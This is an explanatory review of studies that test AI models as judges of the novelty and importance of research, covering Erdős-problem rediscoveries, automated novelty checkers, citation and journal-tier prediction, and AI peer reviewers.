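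In five of the nine old cases, Aletheia pointed to an existing solution. In the other four, it produced a solution that people later found elsewhere. One of these seemed new until after the study came out, when Wouter van Doorn, an active user of Bloom's site, noticed that he had posted the same construction two months earlier in a comment on a different problem. In another case, the earlier solution was a remark in a 1981 paper by Bannai and Bannai, who seem not to have known that it answered one of Erdős's questions. Aletheia never opened that paper, but it repeatedly mentioned the sequel. Feng and colleagues think this was probably "subconscious" plagiarism, meaning that the model had absorbed the solution in training.

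The experts had more trouble finding earlier solutions than checking the mathematics. Whether a solution was new also wasn't always a yes-or-no question. For problem 659, a 2014 blog post contained essentially the same result but omitted one of the geometric arrangements that a full answer has to rule out. Feng and colleagues counted Aletheia's solution as a rediscovery, though someone else could reasonably have called it a small advance.

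The nine old solutions also show that an unsuccessful search is weak evidence of novelty. Suppose a search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. It would miss about 1.8 of the nine, so 5.8 answers would appear new, and 31% of those would actually be old. A second search that was equally reliable and made independent mistakes would reduce this to 8%. But two AI models that use the same index of papers will probably miss many of the same solutions.

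Mathematicians have started to post searches that found nothing on Bloom's site anyway, and *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls such a search a "soft certificate" of novelty. The label seems fair, and the search is stronger evidence when the searcher is good at finding earlier work. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof from January 2026. Nobody had found an earlier solution, not even a contributor who had often found them for other problems.

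Even a new solution may be a small step. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. For instance, Aletheia's new solution to problem 652 consists of about a page of reasoning from a theorem published in 1998.

### How an assisted novelty check runs

Most papers do not answer a numbered problem, so an assistant first has to work out what they claim to add. Afzal, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"*, and Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe systems that do this for conference submissions. Both go through roughly the same steps:

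1. Extract the claims. OpenNovelty reduces a paper to a short description of its task and up to three claimed contributions. It describes the task in general terms. For the scheduling paper this might be "assigning jobs to limited time slots", with no mention of hospitals, so that the search can reach the paper on airport gates.
2. Retrieve related work. OpenNovelty words each query in three ways. For one paper on training AI agents, 12 queries returned 2,328 results, which it filtered down to 73 papers. Afzal and colleagues' system combines the submission's own reference list with the results of five keyword searches and keeps the 20 most relevant papers.
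3. Compare claim by claim. OpenNovelty compares each contribution with the full text of up to ten earlier papers. Afzal and colleagues' system reads the earlier papers' introductions, and also the sentences in which the submission cites earlier work, to see whether the differences it describes are real.
4. Cite the passages. The report gives the evidence for each comparison, and OpenNovelty checks that the passages it quotes really appear in the papers.

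The engineer can test much of this by checking whether the system has interpreted the claims correctly and by reading the cited passages. The claim that a difference is "incremental" is harder to test, because she can't look up in an earlier paper how difficult the next step would be.

The search's reliance on the submission's reference list is a weakness. When Afzal and colleagues ran their search on 100 submissions using only keywords, without the papers the submissions cited, the top ten results overlapped with the full system's by only 32%. Much of the evidence therefore comes from papers the submission's authors already knew, but an earlier paper such as the 1988 one on airport gates matters most if they did not know about it.

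### How well the systems match reviewers

Afzal and colleagues tested their system on 182 submissions to ICLR 2025. Its reasoning aligned with that of human reviewers 86.5% of the time, and its conclusion about whether a paper was novel enough agreed with theirs 75.3% of the time. Human reviewers of the same paper agreed with one another less often, 65.1% of the time on reasoning and 62.8% on conclusions.

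The comparison doesn't show that the system judges novelty better than people do. Afzal and colleagues designed its instructions after studying reviews of the same 182 papers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the system's assessments, rewrote the reviewers' scattered comments into the reference assessments, and judged how well the two matched. A system that discusses every aspect of a paper can also partly match two reviewers who each discuss a different one. For one submission, half the reviewers focused on the method and the others on the application, and the two groups reached opposite conclusions. The system could have mentioned both points without helping anyone decide which should count.

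Three PhD students also compared the system's assessments with the reviewers'. They preferred the system's assessment in 36% of comparisons and called 41% ties, which suggests its text was about as good as a reviewer's. But the students agreed with one another only modestly, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.37.

The system was more often too lenient than too strict, giving a more favourable verdict than the reviewers on 16.3% of papers and a less favourable one on 3.0%. An editor who wants help catching unoriginal work would prefer it to err towards strictness.

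None of these comparisons tests whether reviewers judge novelty better after reading the system's output. Zhang and colleagues ran OpenNovelty on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026 and published the reports. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the system can find closely related papers that authors overlook, but it doesn't show how the reports affect the people using them. A proper trial would give some reviewers only the retrieved passages and others the passages with a verdict, since the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study did best with quotations alone.

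### Which papers the judge compares against

In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge novelty before building their own novelty checker. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, sorted 51 ideas, most of them AI-generated, into "novel", "moderately novel" and "not novel", using the most relevant papers that a search had found. Their verdicts agreed with a kappa of 0.64. But the papers were often not enough, and the experts' prior knowledge of the field influenced their judgments of 17 ideas.

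In a second round, the experts had to judge by the supplied papers alone and use only two categories. Kappa rose slightly, to 0.68, on a partly different set of ideas. The increase is weak evidence on whether ignoring outside knowledge helps, since removing the middle category could also explain it. The experts were also answering a different question in this round, because an idea that differs from ten papers may still be old. An expert who knows of an eleventh paper is right to bring it up.

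The experts also counted an idea as novel if it differed from every supplied paper in purpose, mechanism or method of evaluation, or if it combined these in a new way or applied them in a new field. This definition makes novelty much easier to check, but it doesn't measure how much the difference matters. For example, replacing airport gates with operating theatres would be enough to make the scheduling paper novel.

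### Verdicts that change with the wording

Afzal and colleagues raised agreement with reviewers' conclusions from 24.7% to 71.5% by replacing a simple prompt with detailed instructions. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, found that even small changes can have effects of this size.

The study collected ICLR 2026 papers whose originality reviewers had praised and never disputed. It paired each one with either a rejected paper that reviewers had found unoriginal or an idea that an older AI model had written in one attempt. Six AI models then judged which of the two was more novel, which should have been easy. One prompt told the models that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. On the pairs that included an AI-written idea, deleting that sentence changed 55.8% of GPT-5.4's verdicts and cut its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points,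 to below 50%. Other models were steadier on these pairs but less steady on others. A model that gives opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong once, whether or not the reviewers were right.

This is a practical problem for anyone who uses an AI model's verdict as advice. Two engineers who asked the same model about the same paper in slightly different words could get opposite recommendations, and neither would know that the wording had made the difference.

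Supplying related papers helped some models and not others. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the papers had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In one, a model had judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, as the reviewers had. After being given separate papers on each concept, it called the idea a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another, a model had correctly judged an idea to be an unoriginal mixture of known parts, but called it novel after being given papers that did not contain the whole mixture. The search had correctly identified which parts already existed, but that does not show whether combining them was obvious.

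More elaborate systems did no better. Sternlicht and colleagues tested two specialised checkers, including Shahid and colleagues', and a simple prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points on a 100-point scale. A newer model with unlimited web search scored 11 points below the best of the simpler judges.

A computer science professor compared 30 of the pairs without knowing which ideas were AI-written, spending about ten minutes on each, and chose the published paper's idea every time. The best model had got 25 of the 30 wrong. This was one person judging extreme cases, but it shows that an expert can clearly see some differences in originality that a model misses.

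### Whether a question is obvious

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied how obvious research questions are on their own, without a method or result. They used an AI model to reconstruct the questions behind published computer science papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote five alternative questions from the same background papers. For 50 cases, two human experts and two AI models judged which was less obvious, the published paper's question or the best of GPT-5.5's.

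One expert preferred the published paper's question in 39 of the 50 cases, and the other preferred it in 28. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 41 cases, while DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred it in 26 and rated 15 as ties. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed, and how often they would have agreed by chance given these preferences.

| Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
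|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 60% | 49% | 0.21 |
| Expert 1 and Gemini | 22% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Expert 2 and Gemini | 40% | 36% | 0.06 |
| Expert 1 and DeepSeek | 28% | 24% | 0.06 |
| Expert 2 and DeepSeek | 34% | 32% | 0.03 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 52% | 47% | 0.09 |

The 22% mostly reflects opposite general preferences, since one judge usually favoured the published questions and the other usually favoured GPT-5.5's. On individual questions, the models' verdicts were almost useless for predicting the experts'. The experts did not agree much with each other either. Their 60% agreement is only 11 points above chance, which could be luck with 50 cases.

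The experts' preference for the published questions is not conclusive, because these questions came from frequently cited papers and the experts may have recognised some of them. The result also contrasts with Si and colleagues' first study, in which human reviewers rated AI-written ideas as more novel than human ones.

The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow, often little more than a small change to one of the background papers. Gemini's ratings of obviousness did not reflect this. But when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked it to rate how closely each question was tied to a single source, on a scale from 0 to 3, its ratings averaged 1.35 for the best of GPT-5.5's questions and 0.47 for the published papers' questions. An assistant may therefore be more useful if the judge asks about a specific weakness instead of novelty in general. Simple text comparison did not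 detect the narrowness, and by that measure the published questions were closer to the background papers than the AI-written ones were.

### Evidence that a step was not obvious

Evidence from before a discovery sometimes shows that people did not expect it. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that among *n* points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this using algebraic number theory. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and nobody had successfully applied that branch of mathematics to it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation.

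An assistant could show the engineer what mathematicians had believed and which methods they had tried. She could then see, without understanding the proof, that it had surprised people who knew the problem well. This is close to Polanyi's definition of originality as the surprise a discovery should cause among scientists.

The age of a problem is much weaker evidence, as the obscure Erdős problems show. For the scheduling paper, no record exists of what experts had expected. If nobody had tried to extend the airport algorithm from one gate to many, the engineer could not tell from the literature whether the extension was difficult or nobody had needed it.

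## Tests of AI models as judges of importance

When the literature doesn't settle how much a result matters, the engineer has little to go on except the assistant's opinion. If she can't test it, she is relying on the assistant's judgment being good. Researchers have compared AI models' judgments with experts' preferences, journals' decisions, citation counts and the results of later experiments. General-purpose models did badly on some of these standards and well on others.

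### Researchers' preferences

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that a researcher had judged with confidence. On average, the models agreed with the researcher 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Kimi K3 scored 59%, Grok 4.5 scored 58%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%.

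Even Fable 5's score could be luck. If 19 people each tossed a coin for all 92 pairs, there would be about an even chance that at least one would score 60%. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and it scored 62% on the 52 pairs left after Baig and colleagues removed the four most common proposals. This suggests that it had some real ability. The newest model in the test came out in July 2026, so the scores do not cover later ones such as GPT-6 Astra.

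The comparison also favours the researchers somewhat. They had discussed the proposals with a colleague first, while the models judged alone.

The models did poorly partly because their answers were inconsistent. Reversing the order of the two proposals moved some models' probabilities by about 25 percentage points on average, though much of that movement also appeared when a model answered the same question twice. Fable 5's probabilities moved by only about four points. Scores also depended on the wording of the task. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when asked to predict a particular researcher's preference and 62% when asked for its own.

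The models also paid too much attention to the question that a proposal was supposed to answer. They were instructed not to focus on this, but an analysis of their explanations attributed 42% of their choices between proposals for the same question mainly to how well each one answered it. On the 18 such pairs, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers only 31% of the time, compared with 69% on pairs written for different questions. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on the 18 pairs by an average of 17 points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the weakness is worrying because a funder who has settled on a problem needs help choosing between proposals that address it.

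Showing the models examples of the researchers' earlier scores helped some and hurt others. Kimi K3 rose to 66%, while Opus 5 fell to 41%. The models often looked for personal habits in the examples. One explanation described a researcher as someone who marked down projects that relied on synthetic data and saved high scores for concrete security measurements. Such a profile might help predict that researcher's next score, but it is little help in judging whether the next proposal is good.

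Baig and colleagues also had five models judge which proposal in each pair was more important, more novel and more tractable (easier to complete within the programme). They then checked how these judgements correlated with the models' and the researchers' choices.

| Model's rating | Correlation with the model's own choice | Correlation with the researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
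| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |
| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |

The models mostly chose the proposal they considered more important, but their judgments of importance poorly predicted what the researchers wanted. Their novelty ratings predicted this better, which is surprising given how badly models judged novelty in other studies. However, the models hardly used these ratings when choosing. These results suggest that an assistant can have useful information about a proposal and still give bad advice because it weighs the information differently from the experts.

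This result doesn't quite show that the models misjudged importance. The researchers didn't score importance separately, so they may have agreed with the models about which project mattered more and still preferred the other one for a four-month fellowship.

Models did better on a larger set of research proposals. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers, who compared proposals without knowing where they came from. Fourteen AI judges matched the researchers' preferences about overall quality 59.5% to 72.6% of the time, with most in the low to mid 60s. They were least accurate on feasibility. Some also favoured longer proposals, choosing the longer of two comparable ones up to 62% of the time.

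### Scientists rating ideas about their own work

The largest survey of this kind covers more of science but does not measure importance directly. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited scientists with recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated hypotheses. Each scientist received five hypotheses that addressed the puzzle behind their own preprint. The 6,749 scientists who took part rated hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them.

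Bao and colleagues then gave the same instructions and rating scale to three AI models. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any dimension, and a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The models matched the scientists best on the probability of being true, the dimension closest to correctness.

The models mostly gave scores just above the middle of the scale. Encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference. Scores this close together are not much help to someone who has to choose, even if none of them is far off.

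These were older models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1, and a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that could search the web. The result is therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did much better at picking which of two hypotheses a scientist had rated as more novel. It was right 69% of the time in biology and 64% in social science, while the o4-mini model was right 43% of the time overall.

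Bao and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 61% agreement they found between reviewers of conference submissions. Those reviewers were judging whole papers, though, so the two figures measure different tasks. The scientists' ratings also contain preferences that a good judge perhaps should not learn. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, even after accounting for their ratings of the ideas' quality. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they did not rate them as worse. A model that learned to predict these preferences would agree with scientists more often, but would not necessarily become better at recognising good ideas.

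### Journals' decisions as a standard

Journals' acceptance decisions provide a much larger record than any panel's ratings. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used this record to test judgments of management research. They sorted 19 journals into four tiers of prestige, took 120 articles from them, and reduced each article to a short pitch with only its research question and theoretical framing. The judges guessed each article's tier from its pitch.

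Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%, and the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 38.8%. Individual journal editors and editorial board members averaged 36.2%, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches where the vote had a clear winner. Four models that Gong and colleagues had trained on thousands of earlier pitches and their tiers scored between 55.0% and 59.2%.

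The general-purpose models were bad at using the four categories. Six of the eleven put no pitches in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in the same tier. The models were much better at picking the higher-tier pitch from a pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 77.3% of pairs, and GPT-5.2 on 78.7%. One of the trained models scored 84.3%, only about six points more than GPT-5.2. Much of the gain from training may therefore have come from learning where journals set the boundaries between tiers, rather than from getting better at judging which pitch was stronger.

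An editor who asks an AI model whether a paper belongs in a top journal may get a generous and nearly useless answer. The same model might give a helpful answer if asked which of two papers is stronger, at least when the editor wants to know which one a prestigious journal would take.

Journal tiers are an odd standard for an idea, since journals also judge a study's methods and results, which Gong and colleagues had removed. Some articles probably reached the top tier because their data were unusually good, which limits how well even a perfect judge of research questions could do. The trained models may also have learned which topics and theories each journal publishes, without learning to recognise quality.

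Gong and colleagues argue against this explanation because untrained models did little better than chance, even though they had probably read about journal prestige. But a model could know which journals are prestigious without knowing which topics or phrases are typical of them, and training would teach it that. Shortening the pitches further gives mixed evidence. The largest trained model's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but a smaller one's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, which suggests that the smaller model had relied heavily on the wording.

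The approach also worked in seven other social sciences, where the best trained model in each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. It is unclear whether the score was highest in psychology because psychologists have more consistent standards or because psychology journals differ more in their subjects.

### Citations as a standard

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. The models were given each paper's title, abstract and publication date. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper in both orders of presentation. Training on about 720,000 pairs raised one open model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the difference between the two is small enough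 to be chance.

Both models may have already been exposed to some of the papers. But the trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the period that supplied the training pairs, so it had not merely memorised which papers became famous. Training also helped when both papers were linked to the same researcher or covered very similar topics. The trained model also predicted conference reviewers' scores with 88.5% accuracy. It had therefore learned something about what researchers value, beyond which names and subjects are popular.

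Still, a model can choose correctly for reasons that have little to do with a paper's merits. In one published example, the model compared a paper on an algorithm for training AI systems with one on generating training data. It chose the first partly on the grounds that algorithms stay useful for longer in a fast-moving field where methods for producing data keep changing. The forecast was sensible and correct, but the model could have made it without considering whether the algorithm was any good.

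Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as its expected number of citations, so a model that predicts citations well more or less automatically counts as having good taste. They acknowledge that influential work may attract few citations at first.

They also used a trained judge to teach another model to propose research ideas. Three AI models preferred its ideas to the ones it proposed before this training in 81.5% of comparisons, but nobody carried the ideas out. In the study by Si and colleagues, ratings of AI ideas fell sharply after researchers tried them, so a high rating from another AI model is weak evidence that an idea is good.

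### Experiments carried out afterwards

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested AI models on experiments they had proposed themselves. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. The models estimated how likely each experiment was to pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments.

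The forecasts were somewhat informative. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The models scored 0.192, versus 0.240 for a forecaster who always used the average success rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the original paper and the short descriptions of the experiments, did about equally well. Designing the experiments and searching the literature did not measurably improve a model's forecasts.

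There is less evidence that the rankings were useful. Three AI auditors examined the results and rated each experiment's research value. A model's top choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. However, taking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The top choices were also no more likely than random picks to be sound, valuable and new.

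The models tended to rank safe experiments highly. Their first choices passed the threshold 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices. The auditors also preferred experiments that had passed, which may explain some of the 38%. When other copies of the models ranked the experiments, their first choices were less likely than random picks to go beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

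In this test, only whether an experiment passed its threshold can be checked objectively. AI models judged the experiments' value, and two of the three auditors were also among the models being tested. If the auditors and the tested models share preferences, the rankings could look better than they are. No people ranked the experiments, so the study can't show whether experts would have chosen better.

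In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) give a model and human experts the same research problem and compare how much computing each needs to reach a given result. They count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but their benchmark does not measure it.

### Finding a serious flaw and judging a paper

The Stanford computer scientist James Zou said in March 2026 that AI is strongest on checkable issues and weaker on significance. The study by Kim and colleagues seems at first to contradict the claim about significance. In the study, scientists compared criticisms by three AI models with those of the journals' reviewers and picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

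| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Average significance of correct ones, 0 to 2 | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 50.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant on average. The share of criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported was higher for GPT-5.2 than for the best human, whom the other two models roughly matched.

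The study's rules may have helped the AI models, which could make at most five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers had no limit and made nearly nine on average. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will probably leave out minor ones, such as typos. But the limit may matter less than this suggests, because raising it from five to fifteen in a later test of GPT-5.4 did not reduce the share of good criticisms, although an AI model rated the criticisms in that test.

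Other results in the study fit Zou's view better. The scientists praised the AI reviewers most often for finding statistical and methodological problems and for reading the authors' code, which one scientist admitted to rarely having time for. They complained most often that the AI reviewers did not know what was normal in a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything that outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. GPT-5.2 was right that the details were missing, but experiments at CERN normally keep them internal, and the scientist rating the criticism called it irrelevant.

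Even a perfect record on such criticisms would not show that a model can judge a paper's importance. Kim and colleagues' raters called a criticism significant if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper. The flaw in the engineer's fourth lemma would easily qualify because the proof fails without a correction, whether thousands of hospitals need the algorithm or none do. A paper may also have no serious flaws and still not matter to anyone. A reviewer can find a serious flaw by comparing the paper with what it claims to show, but judging its importance requires comparing it with everything else the field could be reading or doing.

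The choice of papers also prevented the study from testing this. All 82 had appeared in *Nature* or one of its sister journals, so editors had already considered them important enough to publish. The study didn't ask the AI models to distinguish these papers from sound but unimportant ones.

Some evidence suggests that models can judge the significance of someone else's criticism. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate criticisms that two scientists had also rated. It agreed with the scientists about significance 56.7% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (59.9%). An editor with a long list of criticisms could therefore reasonably ask a model which ones to read first, but would still have to decide whether the paper was worth publishing once its authors had dealt with the criticisms.

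### Panels of AI reviewers

A journal can make up for one model's mistakes by asking several models only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

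The difference is partly due to the number of criticisms in each review. AI reviews contained about four and human reviews about nine, so a pair of AI reviews had fewer pairs of criticisms that could fail to match. Multiplying each percentage by the average number of criticisms in the other review gives a fairer comparison. By this rough calculation, an AI reviewer's criticism had 0.9 matches on average in another AI review, while a human's criticism had 0.3 in another human review. AI reviewers therefore overlapped with each other about three times as much as human reviewers did, rather than seven.

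That is still enough repetition for an editor to mistake one repeated objection for several independent ones, as in Gans's model of shared AI assessments. Together, the three models matched 83% of the human reviewers' criticisms when a match meant objecting to the same part of the paper, but only 46% when it meant making the same point. Replacing all the human reviewers would therefore lose about half of their criticisms. Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks more useful, because about a quarter of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and scientists accepted 82% of these as correct.

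This study measured overlap in criticisms, not in judgments of importance, but models also seem to have similar ideas about what is worth doing. For one paper in Kanke's study, four models, each run both alone and as a team, all began with the same experiment. The models' rankings of experiments also agreed more when the models came from the same company.

Agreement can still be informative if a model has proved reliable. When all four trained models in Gong and colleagues' study put a management pitch in the top tier, they were right all 14 times. But the researchers could establish this only because they knew which journal had published each article. An editor with three similar recommendations about a new paper's importance can't check them this way.

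### What a non-expert gains or loses by deferring

How much the engineer gains by following a model depends on whose verdict she wants to match. The table gives the share of right answers, judged by each standard.

| Standard | Guessing | General-purpose models | Models trained on that standard | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers' preferences, pairs (Baig and colleagues) | 50% | 41–60% | Not tested | 77% |
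| Journal tier, four options (Gong and colleagues) | 25% | 31% on average | 55–59% | 42% by majority vote |
| Journal tier, pairs (Gong and colleagues) | 50% | 74–79% | Up to 84% | Not tested |
| Citations, pairs (Tong and colleagues) | 50% at best | 69–82% | Up to 83% | Not tested |

Someone choosing between two safety proposals would be right about ten more times in a hundred by following Fable 5 than by guessing, and about two more times by following an average model. They would do much better to ask a safety researcher who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, if one had the time. If they only wanted to know which of two papers would be cited more, they could follow a good general-purpose model and be right about four times in five.

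She might also follow a model only when its confidence is high. This worked well for the models that Gong and colleagues had trained on journal decisions, which were right on 94.6% of their most confident tenth of pitches across the eight fields. It would not have worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was right on only about a third of the pitches and whose confidence differed from its accuracy by 63 percentage points on average. The experts' confidence did not predict whether they were right either.

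Deferring to a model also has drawbacks that an average score does not measure. If every editor follows the same model, they will all overlook the same papers. An editor who defers gets no better at judging the next paper, and has no way to notice if the model starts favouring work for bad reasons.

Training a model on a research community's verdicts can make it better at predicting them. This helps an author who wants to know what a journal will accept, whether or not the journal is right. A funder needs to know whether the work is important, and the community may be wrong about that. A model trained on nineteenth-century physics papers would probably have learned to rate studies of the luminiferous aether as important. It could have predicted physicists' verdicts accurately for years while giving high ratings to work on something that does not exist.

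*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI agents can anticipate what researchers will work on next. It warns against treating such predictions as a measure of quality, because a proposal that nobody pursued may have been a good one. This does not explain every mismatch, however. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals that matched no later research as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers the agents had failed to anticipate.

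A model can also become less accurate as standards change. Gong and colleagues trained a model on management articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on articles from after June 2025. It scored 46.7%, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent data, and it put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. The researchers recommend retraining such models regularly on new decisions. That is reasonable as long as people make those decisions independently of the model. If journals used the model to sort their submissions, some of the new decisions would come from the model, and its score could rise just because its predictions matched its own earlier decisions.
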